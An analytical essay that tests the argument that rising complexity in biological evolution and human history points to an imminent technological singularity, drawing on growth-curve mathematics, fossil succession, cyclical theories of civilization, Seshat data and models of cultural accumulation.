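# Does complexity ratchet upward in evolution and history, and does that make a sudden turning point likely?

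## The argument and the terms it uses

Life on Earth is more than three billion years old, and for most of that time nearly all of it was single-celled. Animals, language, cities and computers came later, at what look like shrinking intervals. Many writers predict from this sequence that another great change is close and will be more sudden than the earlier ones. The best-known version of this prediction is the technological singularity, a hypothetical moment when technology, usually artificial intelligence, begins to change so fast that it alters the character of human life. The prediction raises the questions of whether complexity has really ratcheted upward and whether such a ratchet would give anyone reason to expect a sudden break.

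### The argument in five steps

Those who make the prediction seldom set out their reasoning in order. It has roughly this shape:

1. History has a direction and does not merely repeat.
2. The direction is toward greater complexity.
3. Life and civilization keep most of their gains in complexity.
4. The major steps come faster and faster.
5. Therefore a transformative turning point is near.

Premises 1 to 4 are about the past, so fossils, archaeological remains and written records bear on them. A person can accept some and reject others. Someone who thinks that civilizations rise and fall in cycles rejects premise 1, at least for human affairs. A biologist might accept that complexity has risen overall and still doubt premise 3, because lineages lose parts as well as gain them. McShea's survey of the evidence on multicellular animals, *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (1996), points to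 the many parasites that have lost parts and to the falling number of bones in the vertebrate skull. Premise 4 needs its own evidence, because a slow, steady climb would satisfy the other three. *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness* (2026), a review sympathetic to the idea that evolution tends to increase complexity, leaves open whether the rate of increase is steady or growing.

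Only step 5 is about the future, and its "therefore" depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the quickening will continue, and the second is that it follows the kind of curve that leads to a break rather than to faster change of the familiar sort. A reader can accept the entire story about the past and deny the conclusion without contradiction.

### Where the ideas came from

The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed in 1809 that living things have an inherent tendency to become more complex. Later that century, several biologists developed related views under the name orthogenesis. They held that an inner tendency, rather than natural selection, moves lineages in a definite direction, and in many versions toward a goal. If orthogenesis were true, the argument above would be much easier to make, because a process with a goal can be expected to keep approaching it.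 Most biologists abandoned orthogenesis in the first half of the twentieth century, once they had combined genetics with natural selection and no longer needed an inner drive to explain adaptation.

Charles Darwin proposed a different mechanism in *Notebook E* in January 1839, two decades before he published *On the Origin of Species*. He wrote that as forms became complicated they "opened fresh means of adding to their complexity". On this view, a new kind of animal changes the surroundings of all the others, because it may be prey, a predator or a host, and each of these roles is an opening for some further form. But he denied that there was any "necessary tendency in the simple animals to become complicated". He then raised an objection to his own idea, asking why as many species should not be becoming simpler as more complex at any given time. He answered that if one begins with the simplest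 forms and supposes them to change, their changes give rise to others.

Darwin thought the gains could be lost. He expected that if the simplest animals disappeared, more highly organized ones would lose organization and fill the vacant places. He also thought geological change must sometimes simplify structures and sometimes augment them. He concluded that the degree of development is "either stationary or more probably increases". So the note contains a feedback that could support premises 2 and 4, but also a good deal of doubt about premise 3.

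The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of modern computing, by his friend the mathematician Stanisław Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. This progress, he wrote, seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he did not separate von Neumann's words from his own.

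"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. Near such a point, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, which is wilder behavior than growing without limit. It is impossible to tell whether Ulam or von Neumann meant the term strictly, but its strict meaning suggests unpredictability more than infinite speed. Ulam also likened von Neumann's way of forecasting from history to "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the coming of the Second World War were amazingly correct, but the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war did not happen.

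### What complexity means here

In this report, complexity means the number of different kinds of parts in a system. For an animal, the parts might be cells, so a body with fifty cell types is more complex than one with ten, however many cells each contains. McShea defends a slightly broader definition that also allows counting the kinds of interaction among parts. The definition concerns only structure, so a wrecked car has about as many kinds of parts as a working one, and a dead organism as many as a live one.

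Many people find it perverse that the definition ignores function, and their objection is serious. The practical reply is that nobody could finish the count if the definition required function, because biologists often do not know what a part is for, or whether it is for anything. McShea gives the example of the human heart, whose position on the left may or may not matter. Researchers who care about function sometimes use the count as a stand-in for it. *Parts as proxies* (2014) describes work that used the number of cell types to estimate how many internal functions organisms of different sizes perform.

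Fixing the measure beforehand also guards against a circular result. In 1969 the botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins listed rising levels of complexity, from self-replicating molecules through cells and animals with nervous systems to human beings. McShea observes that the early steps in this list involve nesting, with molecules inside cells, but later steps do not, since animals with simple tissues are not nested inside animals with nervous systems. The standard changes partway through the list, and only resemblance to us reliably increases. If we counted part types instead, we could at least find that humans are not especially complex.

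Other measures exist, and they can rank the same things differently:

- Genome size is a poor guide to anything visible in the body. Biologists once expected "advanced" organisms to have larger genomes, and the data frustrated them. The number of genes did better, but the estimates that McShea had in 1996 put humans in the same range as lungfish. A recipe and its product can differ in complexity, and his example is mayonnaise, a uniform substance with a difficult recipe.
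- The length of the shortest description, which computer scientists call Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A long random string of two letters has only two kinds of parts, yet no short program will produce it. The measure is also hard to apply outside computing, because nobody knows how to write the shortest program for a sponge or a rain forest.
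- Energy flow is the amount of energy that passes through a system for its size. A candle flame scores well on this measure and has very few kinds of parts. McShea lists "energy intensiveness" as a separate candidate for what has increased over the history of life, alongside complexity and not as a version of it.

Nestedness, the number of levels of parts within wholes, is another measure of complexity, and it can change independently of the number of part types. A claim that "complexity has risen" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker says which measure they mean.

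The claim that complexity has risen is also incomplete unless it specifies whose complexity. Take five species with one cell type each, and suppose that later four of them still have one while the fifth has ten. The maximum has risen from 1 to 10 and the mean from 1 to 2.8, but the minimum and the median are still 1. Life as a whole is similar, because bacteria are still here and very numerous. The familiar sequence from microbe to fish to mammal to human follows the maximum, and as McShea points out, it is a single case. It would look the same even if decreases had outnumbered increases everywhere else.

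### Ratchets and trends

A ratchet is a process in which gains in complexity are easier to make than to undo, so they accumulate. The name comes from a toothed wheel with a catch that stops it from turning back, and it can mislead. *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness* points out that evolution needs no special one-way device, since a direction can emerge from the ordinary dynamics of a system.

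A driven trend is a rise in complexity that occurs because lineages become more complex more often than they become simpler. A passive trend is a rise in mean or maximum complexity that occurs without this bias, because lineages start out simple and spread out from there. McShea uses a computer model to show the difference. The model begins with one lineage, and at every time step each lineage can gain complexity, lose it, split in two or die out, with fixed probabilities. If gains are more likely than losses, the result is a driven trend. If gains and losses are equally likely but no lineage can fall below a floor, which represents the simplest organism that could live, the mean and the maximum still rise because lineages have more room to spread upward than downward. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the idea of a passive trend famous.

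If the minimum complexity among lineages rises while the number of lineages is growing, the trend is probably driven. A stable minimum doesn't show whether the trend is driven, because a weak bias toward greater complexity can also leave some lineages at the minimum.

These distinctions matter for premise 3 because a rise in maximum complexity does not by itself show that life keeps its gains. A ratchet in the sense used here produces a driven trend, but the maximum can also keep rising in a passive trend, without a ratchet, even though any lineage far enough above the floor is as likely to lose complexity as to gain it.

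### Three growth curves

Growth that gets "faster and faster" can follow several curves, which later behave very differently. Here x is the quantity that grows, x′ is its rate of change, x₀ is its starting value, and k, C and K are constants.

- Exponential growth: x′ = kx, which gives x(t) = x₀ · e^(kt). The percentage rate of growth is constant.
- Hyperbolic growth: x′ = x²/C, which gives x(t) = C/(t* − t). The percentage rate rises in proportion to x itself.
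- Logistic growth: x′ = kx(1 − x/K), which gives x(t) = K/(1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · e^(−kt)). Growth looks exponential at first, then slows as x approaches the ceiling K.

Each quantity in the table starts at 1 and initially grows by 1 percent a year. The hyperbola has C = 100 and t* = 100, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
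| 50 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.32 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.52 |
| 200 | 7.39 | no meaningful value | 5.06 |
| 500 | 148 | no meaningful value | 9.66 |

Only the hyperbola becomes infinite at a particular date. The logistic curve never exceeds 10, and the exponential always takes the same time to double, here about 69 years, so it is finite at every date. The hyperbola takes 50 years to double the first time, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, and all these periods add up to exactly 100 years. At that date the formula divides by zero, and afterwards it gives negative numbers.

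The exponential curve has no special moment. The "knee" where growth often seems to take off on a plot moves when one changes the scale of the vertical axis. With noisy data, it is also easy to mistake the exponential curve for the logistic curve over the first century of the table, since the logistic curve is only about 7 percent lower in year 100. Accumulation alone does not determine which curve applies. A modelling study cited in *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness* found that cultural complexity could grow exponentially, grow polynomially or level off, depending on conditions.

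Hyperbolic growth needs a strong feedback. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a well-known example by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer assumed that more people produce more inventions and that new inventions build on old ones, so technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to population. He also assumed that population always expands until output per person falls back to subsistence, which ties the growth rate of population to that of technology. Together, these assumptions make the percentage growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the rule x′ = x²/C again.

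Growth that is faster than exponential does not always reach infinity at a finite date. It does under rules of the form x′ = kx^r whenever r is above 1. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works through a different rule, x′ = x · log(x), whose solution is a double exponential. This solution eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is still finite at every date. Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", as Sandberg summarizes it, includes a growth rate that itself grows exponentially. Taken at face value, that is also a double exponential, so it stays finite at every date too.

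### Three things called a turning point

Writers have used the word "singularity" loosely. Sandberg counts nine meanings in the literature, including accelerating change, the arrival of superhuman intelligence and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. Another is the midpoint of a logistic curve, which is close to the opposite of an explosion because growth stops accelerating there and starts to slow (around year 198 in the table). AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, says that people working to align AI with human aims no longer use the term much. Three meanings need to be kept separate in the five-step argument.

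A mathematical singularity is the date t* at which a fitted formula becomes infinite. It is a property of the formula, not an event that anyone should expect to witness. Sandberg finds few if any people who think infinite progress plausible, and Forethought treats such a date as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before then. Sandberg quotes two researchers who hold that singularities of this kind foreshadow an abrupt change of regime, like a phase transition in physics. They may be right, but growth can also depart from a hyperbola by slowing gradually, and we cannot tell from the fit alone which will happen.

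Another candidate is a large milestone like earlier ones. The origin of multicellular life is a standard example of a major transition, a change in which formerly independent units come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Another milestone of that size could transform the world without being more abrupt than earlier ones. If the intervals between milestones keep shrinking, it would arrive after a shorter wait than the last one did, continuing the existing pattern.

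Step 5 also requires a transformative change that is more sudden than any of the changes leading up to it. From here on, "turning point" means a change of this kind. Continuing a smooth exponential into the future does not produce one, because its percentage growth rate is constant. The formula for a hyperbola reaches infinity at a specific date, but that date appears to be a turning point only if the reader treats the infinity as a forecast about the world.

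## The view that life and civilizations move in cycles

If history only repeats itself, the five-step argument fails at its first premise. The strict form of the cyclic view is that life or society eventually returns to something like an earlier state, so a full cycle brings no net gain. The loose form is only that falls follow rises, and the next rise can go higher. Only the strict form contradicts the first premise, and people who cite evidence for cycles often don't say which form they mean.

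### Lyell's steady state

Charles Lyell (1797–1875), a Scottish barrister who turned to geology, gave the strict form its best scientific defence in his *Principles of Geology*, published in three volumes from 1830 to 1833. As Chancellor explains in *Charles Lyell's Principles of Geology*, geologists already agreed that they should explain the past by processes they could still observe, such as erosion and earthquakes. Lyell went further and insisted that these processes had always worked at their present strength. He thought that, over long periods, the raising of land by volcanoes and earthquakes balanced its erosion by water.

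For the frontispiece of the first volume of *Principles of Geology*, Lyell chose three columns of a Roman market at Pozzuoli, near Naples. The columns are smooth up to about 4 metres, and marine molluscs have bored holes in the next 3 metres. Since the Romans put them up, the ground must have sunk below the sea and risen again within sixteen centuries, without toppling the columns. Lyell thought that climate fluctuated about a mean in the same way. He held that it depended on the proportion of land to sea, so as land rose and sank, any region would cool and warm again over a "great year" of no fixed length, perhaps millions of years.

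Lyell expected past forms of life to return when their climate did. In a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Accretionary Wedge #43*, he wrote that "the huge iguanodon might reappear in the woods", with the ichthyosaur back in the sea and the pterodactyl among the tree ferns. He was more definite in a letter to Gideon Mantell, who had discovered the iguanodon in Sussex. In the letter, quoted by Cuckfield Connections, he said that iguanodons "must as assuredly live again in the latitude of Cuckfield" as they had lived there before. In the *Principles* he wrote of genera returning, which does not require the same species to come back.

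*The Non-Progress of Non-Progression* (Bartholomew, 1976) explains Lyell's reasoning. Lyell believed that the Creator made each species to suit its surroundings, regardless of the period. He therefore held that every class of animal and plant had lived somewhere on Earth in every period and became common wherever conditions suited it. Lyell defended this position for more than twenty years, although some of his colleagues found it comic from the start. In *Awful changes* (1830), De la Beche drew a Professor Ichthyosaur lecturing to other marine reptiles on a fossil human skull, which the professor assigns to "some lower order of animals" because of its poor teeth.

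The theory was less foolish than the cartoon made it look. Land animals are poorly preserved in rock, so the lack of mammals in old strata might only have meant that nobody had found them yet. In 1818 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier had identified an opossum-like jaw from Jurassic rocks at Stonesfield, near Oxford, far older than any mammal was supposed to be. Lyell predicted that more mammals would be found in old rocks.

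He also had a personal reason to deny progress. Bartholomew shows in *Lyell and Evolution* that Lyell accepted the usual sequence from fish to reptiles to mammals until 1827, when he read Lamarck. He then saw that the sequence could be used to argue that humans descended from apes, a conclusion he could not bear. Other historians think his steady state followed from his principle that causes never change in strength. Bartholomew's account seems more persuasive, because the principle did not require the steady state. As Dresow (2026) recounts in *Lyell, interrupted*, the geologists Adam Sedgwick and Roderick Murchison made this objection, agreeing that the laws of nature are constant but denying that geological forces must therefore always act with equal intensity. Constant laws permit cycles, steady change and sudden breaks. Thomas Henry Huxley later compared the Earth to a clock that runs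 uniformly but could be rigged so that its hammer set off a barrel of gunpowder at irregular hours.

### What the order of fossils showed

USGS's *Fossil Succession* describes the order in which fossils disappear as a geologist works down from young rocks to old ones. Human fossils disappear first, followed in turn by those of flowering plants, birds, mammals, reptiles, four-footed vertebrates, land plants, fishes, shells and finally all animals. The order is consistent within regions and, as the Louisiana Department of Natural Resources notes, across the globe.

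This worldwide order is hard to reconcile with returning ichthyosaurs. Geologists use shared fossils to conclude that rocks in different places are the same age. If ichthyosaurs came back in every warm spell, two beds that contained them might belong to different warm spells, and the method would keep giving wrong dates. It doesn't, and radioactive dating has independently confirmed the sequence. Some groups do disappear from the fossil record and reappear later, but that doesn't mean they returned from extinction. Scientists knew the coelacanth, a fish, only from fossils more than 65 million years old until a fishing crew caught one off South Africa in 1938. Its lineage had survived without leaving more recent fossils that anyone had found. Body shapes do recur. Dolphins look much like ichthyosaurs, as one would expect from Lyell's emphasis on surroundings, but they have the skeletons of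 mammals.

Lyell's prediction about older mammals partly came true, but it still failed as a defence of the cyclic view. In *Theory of Progression*, a chapter of his *Antiquity of Man* (1863), he reviewed the discoveries of the previous decades. Palaeontologists had traced mammals back from the Eocene to the Upper Triassic. In 1844 they had found reptiles in Carboniferous rocks, after everyone had assumed for thirty-four years that none existed before the Permian. They had also moved the oldest fish from the Coal back to the Silurian. Nearly every "first appearance" had been dated too late, as he had warned.

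But the order of appearance stayed the same. The earliest known reptiles and fish both moved back in time, but nobody found a reptile as old as the oldest fish. The earliest mammals were small and apparently marsupial, and placental mammals still came later. The group that includes most European trees and four-fifths of living plants did not appear anywhere before the Cretaceous. Lyell also listed awkward cases, such as dinosaurs, which he ranked above snakes but which lived long before the snakes then known. He therefore saw a "retrograde movement" among reptiles. Nevertheless, he called progression an "indispensable hypothesis" that would be modified but never overthrown. He took longer to accept evolution, and did so fully only in the tenth edition of the *Principles*, completed in 1868, according to Wallace's *Sir Charles Lyell on Geological Climates and the Origin of Species*.

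The fossil sequence thus refutes the strict cyclic view for life, because it has an order that does not repeat. That is enough for premise 1, but only direct measurement of fossils can settle whether later groups have more kinds of parts than earlier ones.

### Extinctions at regular intervals

Raup and Sepkoski (1984), in *Periodicity of extinctions in the geologic past*, reported a different cycle, one of extinctions. They analysed the disappearance of families of marine animals and protozoans over the past 250 million years and counted 12 extinction events, spaced 26 million years apart on average. They calculated that a pattern this regular had less than a 1 percent probability of arising by chance. Two of the events coincided with extinctions that other researchers had linked to meteorite impacts, so Raup and Sepkoski suggested a cause outside the Earth. This led to the Nemesis hypothesis,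 that an unseen companion star of the Sun periodically sends comets towards the Earth. NASA's WISE infrared sky survey has since found no such star.

The statistical claim has held up better than the star, although it remains in dispute. Frozen Evolution's *Mass extinctions periodicity* reports that later work by Raup and Sepkoski tended to confirm the period, but that Jetsu and Pelt traced it to incorrect rounding of some events' dates, which can create a regular spacing that the events themselves lacked. Melott and Bambach (2013) tested for the period again, using the revised 2012 timescale and two independent datasets on genera, which are finer units than families. They found a 27-million-year period throughout the record of roughly the past 500 million years, with about a 2 percent probability that chance alone would produce it. Extinction tended to run higher at that spacing, but they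 did not find a peak every 27 million years. A 2 percent result is modest evidence for a period that researchers have been looking for since 1984.

Even if extinctions recurred exactly every 27 million years, that would not support Lyell's cyclic view of life. The timing would repeat, but the species that died out and the ones that replaced them would be different each time.

### Theories of rise and fall

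The cyclic view is more plausible for societies, because states and empires fall and new ones rise in the same places. The North African historian Ibn Khaldun gave an early causal account in the *Muqaddimah* (1377). His central idea is *asabiyya*, the solidarity that makes members of a group willing to fight for one another. He argued that hard life in the desert keeps it strong, so desert tribes can conquer rich cities. Once they rule, comfort weakens their solidarity. He estimated that a dynasty lasts about three generations of forty years each before a tougher group replaces it.

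Oswald Spengler, in *The Decline of the West* (1918–1922), treated cultures as organisms. He identified eight high cultures, each with a lifespan of about a thousand years, and thought that the West had entered old age. His argument relies mostly on the analogy, since he never explains what in a culture corresponds to ageing in a body. Arnold Toynbee compared more than twenty civilizations in *A Study of History* (1934–1961) and offered a rough mechanism. A civilization grows while a creative minority finds answers to its challenges, and breaks down when that minority stops finding them and rules by force. Toynbee did not think breakdown inevitable. But his categories are so flexible that it is hard to say what evidence would count against them, because any civilization that fell can be said to have failed to meet some challenge.

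Peter Turchin's theory of secular cycles is easier to test because it concerns quantities that historians can estimate. "Secular" here means lasting for a century or more, and the cycles typically take two or three centuries. Turchin built on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's study of early modern revolutions. In an agrarian state the cycle runs as follows:

1. Population grows faster than farm output. Land becomes scarce, rents rise and real wages fall.
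2. Landowners and employers profit from high rents and cheap labour, so the elite grows in numbers and in appetite.
3. The elite outgrows the supply of offices and estates. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. Frustrated candidates form factions, and some of them turn against the government.
4. The state has more people to govern and more elites to satisfy, but there is less surplus to tax. It runs into debt and loses control of its army and officials.
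5. The state breaks down in rebellion or civil war. Population falls, violence and ruin thin the elite, and growth can eventually begin again.

England before its civil war fits this sequence well. Its population rose from under 3 million in 1541 to about 5 million a century later, and real wages fell. The gentry grew in number, and university enrolment peaked in the 1630s. By 1640 Charles I could not pay for a war against the Scots without calling Parliament, and within two years he and Parliament were at war.

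Turchin also gave a stripped-down mathematical version in *Historical Dynamics* (2003). Let N be population, S the resources that the state has accumulated, and k the number of people the land can support. In simplified form:

- N′ = rN(1 − N/k)
- S′ = ρN(1 − N/k) − βN
- k = k₀(1 + cS/(s₀ + S))

In the third line, a rich state raises the land's capacity, for example by keeping the peace and maintaining irrigation. In the second line, the state taxes the surplus, which shrinks as N approaches k, but spends in proportion to N. Its resources, S, grow as long as N/k is below 1 − β/ρ. Above that, the state runs a deficit, S drops to zero, k falls back to k₀, and the population falls too.

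The model then stops. With N at k₀ there is no surplus left, and no new state can form. A second cycle can start only if something pushes the population well below k₀. In the full theory, prolonged civil war and the disease that accompanies it do this. Overpopulation and taxes alone produce one rise and one fall, so whether history cycles depends on what happens during the breakdown.

Turchin and Sergey Nefedov studied eight such cycles in *Secular Cycles* (2009), two each from England, France, Rome and Russia, and found that political instability was concentrated in the phases when population was falling. Eight cases cannot establish a general law, especially when Turchin and Nefedov already knew the outcomes when they drew the boundaries. The population figures for Rome are also uncertain, with estimates for Italy under Augustus differing by more than a factor of two. In 2010, Turchin forecast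 in *Nature* that instability was likely to grow in the United States and western Europe over the coming decade, and protests and riots did increase, at least in the United States. This counts in his favor, but a broad forecast for one decade is a weak test of a theory about cycles that last centuries.

### What the Seshat data show

Turchin and his colleagues have also assembled some of the best evidence that societies have moved in a direction. Their Seshat databank, begun in 2011, records features of past societies in a standard form so that researchers can compare them statistically. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018), they studied 414 societies from 30 regions around the world over the last 10,000 years. They combined 51 variables into nine characteristics: the polity's population, its territory, the size of its capital, levels of hierarchy,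 government, infrastructure, information systems such as writing, kinds of texts, and money. A single statistical dimension captured about 77 percent of the variation across the nine.

This index combines size with the number of different kinds of institutions, so it is broader than complexity as this report defines it. Some of the correlation between its measures is also to be expected, because a polity with more people usually has a larger capital and more levels of officials. But polities with large territories generally have writing and coinage too, which the definitions don't require. Societies on different continents seem to have developed similar institutions as they grew.

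A single dimension does not by itself show an upward trend. If every society had climbed the scale and then fallen all the way back, the nine characteristics would still move together and the figure would still be 77 percent. The evidence for an upward trend is that, in region after region, the highest scores 5,000 years ago were far below the highest scores of recent centuries.

In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020), Jaeweon Shin and colleagues re-examined the data, looking at the smaller variation left over after the main dimension. This leftover variation contrasts a society's size with its capacity to handle information. Societies at first mostly grew larger. At a certain size, their growth slowed, and further development consisted mainly of writing, texts and money. Once societies passed a second threshold, in information processing, they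 began to expand again. These thresholds mark changes in what was growing, and they don't show that the whole process sped up.

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), also by Turchin and colleagues, tested 17 possible causes of the rise, in more than 100,000 combinations, by checking which predicted later increases in complexity. The best model combined more productive agriculture with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. War would then act as a kind of ratchet, since a state that stayed small and simple risked conquest by a larger neighbor. But the Inca and Aztec empires grew large without iron weapons or cavalry, so this combination cannot be necessary everywhere.

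All three studies depend on how researchers coded patchy historical evidence, and the Seshat team has made a serious mistake with such data. In 2019 it reported in *Nature* that belief in moralizing gods arose after societies became complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues found that data on such beliefs were missing for about three-fifths of the cases, and that the analysis had counted those cases as lacking the belief. When they handled the gaps differently, the conclusion reversed. The Seshat team retracted the paper in 2021. Historians also objected that research assistants had made many of the coding decisions with too little help from specialists.

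The 2018 study estimated missing data statistically instead of assuming absence, so it avoided the same error. The general problem remains, because early and small societies leave the least evidence, and any method that treats missing evidence as a sign of simplicity will exaggerate the rise in complexity. This is very unlikely to explain the entire trend, since archaeologists are unlikely to have missed large cities and roads from 8000 BCE. The claim about iron and cavalry is more vulnerable to gaps in the evidence because it depends on the order in which things appeared.

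### When societies lose what they had

The maximum level of complexity can rise even while particular places suffer severe losses. Around 1200 BCE, attackers or rebels destroyed palaces across Mycenaean Greece, the Hittite empire in Anatolia collapsed, and the trading city of Ugarit burned. Greek palace scribes had kept accounts in the Linear B script. The script disappeared with the palaces, and Greeks did without writing for roughly four centuries. They regained it by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, whose region had stayed literate.

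Roman Britain fell further. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), Bryan Ward-Perkins describes how coins went out of everyday use in the fifth century and building in brick and mortared stone almost ceased. Potters stopped using the wheel for about three centuries. He argues that the economy sank below its level before the Roman conquest, when people in southern Britain already used coins and wheel-made pots.

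Joseph Tainter offers a general explanation in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He counts distinct social roles, which comes close to counting kinds of parts. Hunter-gatherer societies have at most a few dozen, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations. Societies add roles and institutions to solve problems, and each addition takes energy and labor. They adopt the easiest and most useful solutions first, so further complexity brings diminishing returns.

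A society with complexity C gets a total benefit B(C), and each unit of complexity has a cost c. Adding complexity raises the net benefit, B(C) − cC, while B′(C) is greater than c. Past that point the net benefit declines, and the society may be no better off than it was at a much lower level of complexity. A bad harvest or an invasion that it would once have survived can then bring it down, and many of its members may have little reason to prevent it. Tainter therefore regards collapse as a way of economizing. This is hard to reconcile with the misery in post-Roman Britain, though it may describe a heavily taxed peasant's choice well enough.

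The theory's main weakness is that nobody can measure B(C) for a past empire, so scholars may be tempted to infer diminishing returns from the same collapse that diminishing returns are supposed to explain. If Tainter is right, though, the ratchet weakens as complexity rises, because maintenance takes up more of what a society produces. He recognizes that new sources of energy can postpone this problem. He also argues that collapse requires a power vacuum. When a failing state is surrounded by complex neighbors, one of them usually absorbs it.

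### The cultural ratchet and the Tasmanian dispute

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues coined the term "ratchet effect" for the way human culture accumulates. They argued in *Cultural Learning* (1993) that people copy one another accurately enough to preserve an improvement until somebody improves on it again. Chimpanzees also invent tools and learn from each other, but on Tomasello's view they don't copy accurately enough to preserve improvements, so each generation largely starts over.

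Culture can accumulate even if copying is imperfect, as long as losses don't catch up with inventions. Suppose a population invents g new techniques per generation and loses a fraction q of its existing stock n. The stock then changes by g − qn per generation and stops growing when n = g/q. With 10 inventions per generation and a loss rate of 5 percent, the ceiling is 200 techniques. For culture to keep accumulating, inventions must become more frequent as the stock grows, or the loss rate must fall. Writing reduces losses, as does contact with neighbors who know the same techniques. After the Greeks lost writing, they could borrow an alphabet because people elsewhere still wrote.

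Tasmania had no such neighbors. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there with a toolkit of about two dozen items. They did not make bone tools or eat scaled fish, although archaeological sites show that their ancestors had done both.

Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that isolation in a small population had caused the losses. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners do worse than their model, by an amount α, but results vary with a spread β, and a lucky or gifted learner occasionally does better. For a population of N learners, the expected change in average skill per generation is

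Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A larger population is more likely to include an exceptional learner, so skill rises if the population N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines if N is below that. The critical population is about 1,700 for a skill with an α/β of 8 and about 4,550 for a harder skill with an α/β of 9. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

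Critics dispute both the model and its application. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend mainly on their environment and that the Tasmanian toolkit was adequate. Warmer conditions after the ice age may have reduced the need for bone points to work hides, and fishing may not have been worth the time where people could get seals and shellfish. Some of the difference between Tasmanian and mainland toolkits may also reflect tools that mainlanders invented after the seas rose, rather than tools that Tasmanians lost. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), by Krist Vaesen and colleagues, argues that the model assumes an unrealistic way of learning and that the evidence from hunter-gatherers does not support it.

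In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found some support for Henrich when they compared fishing tools in ten societies of Oceania. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Ten societies is a small sample, but comparing them gives clearer evidence than a single island does. The Tasmanian record shows that people can give up techniques for thousands of years. It is only weak evidence that a small population was the cause, because ecology explains some of the same changes at least as well.

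### Cycles around a rising trend

Toynbee compared civilizations to wheels, which turn round and round while the vehicle moves forward. A simple formula makes the same point:

x(t) = x₀ + bt + A · sin(2πt/P).

Here x is complexity, b is the slope of the long-term trend, A is the size of the swings, and P is the length of a cycle. Suppose x₀ is 10, the trend adds 1 per century, the swings have size 2, and a cycle takes 250 years, as in Turchin's theory.

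| Cycle | Peak | Following trough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 17.7 | 14.8 |

Complexity falls for 109 years of every cycle, or about 44 percent of the time. Each collapse erases more than a full cycle's progress, with complexity dropping to 12.3 in one trough, below the previous cycle's peak of 12.7. Yet every peak is 2.5 higher than the one before. World population has at times followed a similar course, falling with the Black Death and later passing its old level.

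Evidence of collapse bears on A and P, while evidence of direction bears on b. To refute a rising trend, a historian would have to compare the same phase of successive cycles and find no gain. Showing that modern states are more complex than ancient ones would not refute cycles, because that would be true on either view. A positive b also does not establish the shape of the trend, since we could replace bt with a term that accelerates or levels off and keep the same cycles.

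## The view that selection builds complexity and keeps it

Cycles can occur around a rising trend without explaining why it rises. For living things, one explanation is that natural selection adds parts more readily than it removes them. If so, premise 3 of the five-step argument holds, because an organism that loses a part usually leaves fewer offspring.

### Why adding a part is easier than removing one

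Peter Saunders and Mae-Wan Ho gave a short argument for this view in 1976, which *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness* reprints. When an organism is at or near a local peak of fitness, no small change to its present parts would help it leave more offspring. Removing a part at random will tend to harm it, because if it did better without that part, it would not have been at a peak. Adding a part at random will probably harm it too, but some additions may help.

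Suppose an animal has 10 kinds of parts. Over a long period, 1,000 mutations each remove a part and another 1,000 each add one. All the removals lower fitness, so selection eliminates them. Of the additions, 980 also lower fitness and 20 raise it by 5 percent. Most useful mutations still die out by chance while they are rare. In a large population, a mutation with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, or 10 percent for these. About 2 of the 20 useful additions therefore spread, and the animal's descendants have about 12 kinds of parts, even though 98 percent of the additions were harmful. The result would be the same if removals were ten times as common.

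The claim about removals is nearly true by definition, but the claim about additions is empirical. The figure of 20 in 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real one for any animal over such a period.

A part can also become harder to remove over time. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, gives an example from the origin of the genetic code, which cells use to translate genes into chains of amino acids. He imagines two early lineages whose codes covered partly different amino acids. If the two lineages came together in one cell, both sets of amino acids would spread into its proteins, including the proteins that made each code work. Neither code could then function without the other, so the cell could no longer lose either one. Biologists call this "contingent irreversibility". It results from the cell's particular history, not from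 a general law against going back.

Saunders and Ho's argument depends on the fitness peak staying where it is. Suppose digesting food in a gut raises a worm's fitness by 6 percent, while building and maintaining the gut lowers it by 1 percent. If the worm's descendants move into another animal's intestine and absorb digested food through their skin, the benefit disappears and losing the gut raises fitness by 1 percent. Tapeworms live this way and have no gut. Bacteria lose genes for a similar reason. Szathmáry notes that strong selection for fast division makes them drop genes they don't currently need, and that they can pick up such genes again from other bacteria.

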